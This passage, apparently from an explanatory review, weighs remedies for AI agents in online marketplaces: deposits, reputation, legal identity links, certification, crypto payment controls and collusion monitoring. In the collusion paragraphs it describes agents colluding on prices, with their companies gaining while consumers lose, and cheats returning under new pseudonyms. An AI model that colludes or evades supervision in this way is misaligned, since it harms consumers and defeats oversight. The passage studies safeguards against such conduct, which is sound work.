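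They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows their rating was false. A large deposit makes fake praise expensive, but it also discourages honest customers, who gain little from writing a review. Another proposal would limit the combined influence of reviewers whose wallets get money from the same source. But if a platform funds its customers' wallets, its honest customers would then share one vote.

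Two of the proposed remedies, reputation systems and changing pseudonyms, conflict. A reputation system needs agents to keep the same identity, as Reid and colleagues note, because otherwise a cheat can return under a new name. Idowu and colleagues list changing pseudonyms as a remedy for collusion because they prevent agents from forming lasting partnerships. Rotation cut bribery sharply in the Bonn experiment for a similar reason. But changing pseudonyms would also stop an honest agent from building a record with its customers. One compromise is to let a supervisor know each agent's lasting identity while its trading partners see only a temporary one, though the supervisor's information would then be worth stealing or selling.

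Chan and colleagues favour linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only when there is a legal reason. The link would give victims somebody to sue, which none of the rating systems does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Criminals would also try to avoid the scheme, so it would work best where marketplaces and payment companies refused to deal with unlinked agents.

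Certifying AI agents as safe has a poor precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found TRUSTe-certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because the least reliable sites had the most to gain from certification.

For agents that use cryptocurrency, Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, human approval for some payments, reversible transactions and a switch that disables a contract. The agent that sent $450,000 instead of $100 shows why honest owners might want these controls too. But reversible payments create a new risk for sellers, and whoever holds the switch can abuse it, which brings back the problem of the dishonest guarantor. Marino and Juels would apply the controls only to AI agents, to avoid burdening everyone else, but they expect it to be difficult to tell agents from people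 on a blockchain.

Companies also have little reason to install safeguards against collusion voluntarily. Reid and colleagues observe that a company usually gains when its agents collude, while consumers lose. They recommend that marketplaces require monitoring for all participants and suspend agents whose prices move together suspiciously. No marketplace has the authority to do this on the open internet. Restricting what agents may say to each other could also block useful cooperation, such as warnings about security flaws.

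Rewards for reporting collusion could flood a marketplace with false accusations. Suppose a successful report earns $50, costs $5 to prepare, and the marketplace accepts 15 per cent of false ones. A false report then earns $7.50 on average, a profit of $2.50, and an agent could file thousands. A $3 deposit, forfeited when the marketplace rejects a report, would just remove the profit. It would also deter honest witnesses who can rarely prove what they saw.

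Most of these measures protect trading partners or help a supervisor. Chan and colleagues also propose an incident-reporting system, which could take reports from outsiders as well as customers. It would need checks against false reports and someone with the duty and the power to act on the true ones. Chan and colleagues found that existing public databases of AI incidents do not commit any government or company to respond.
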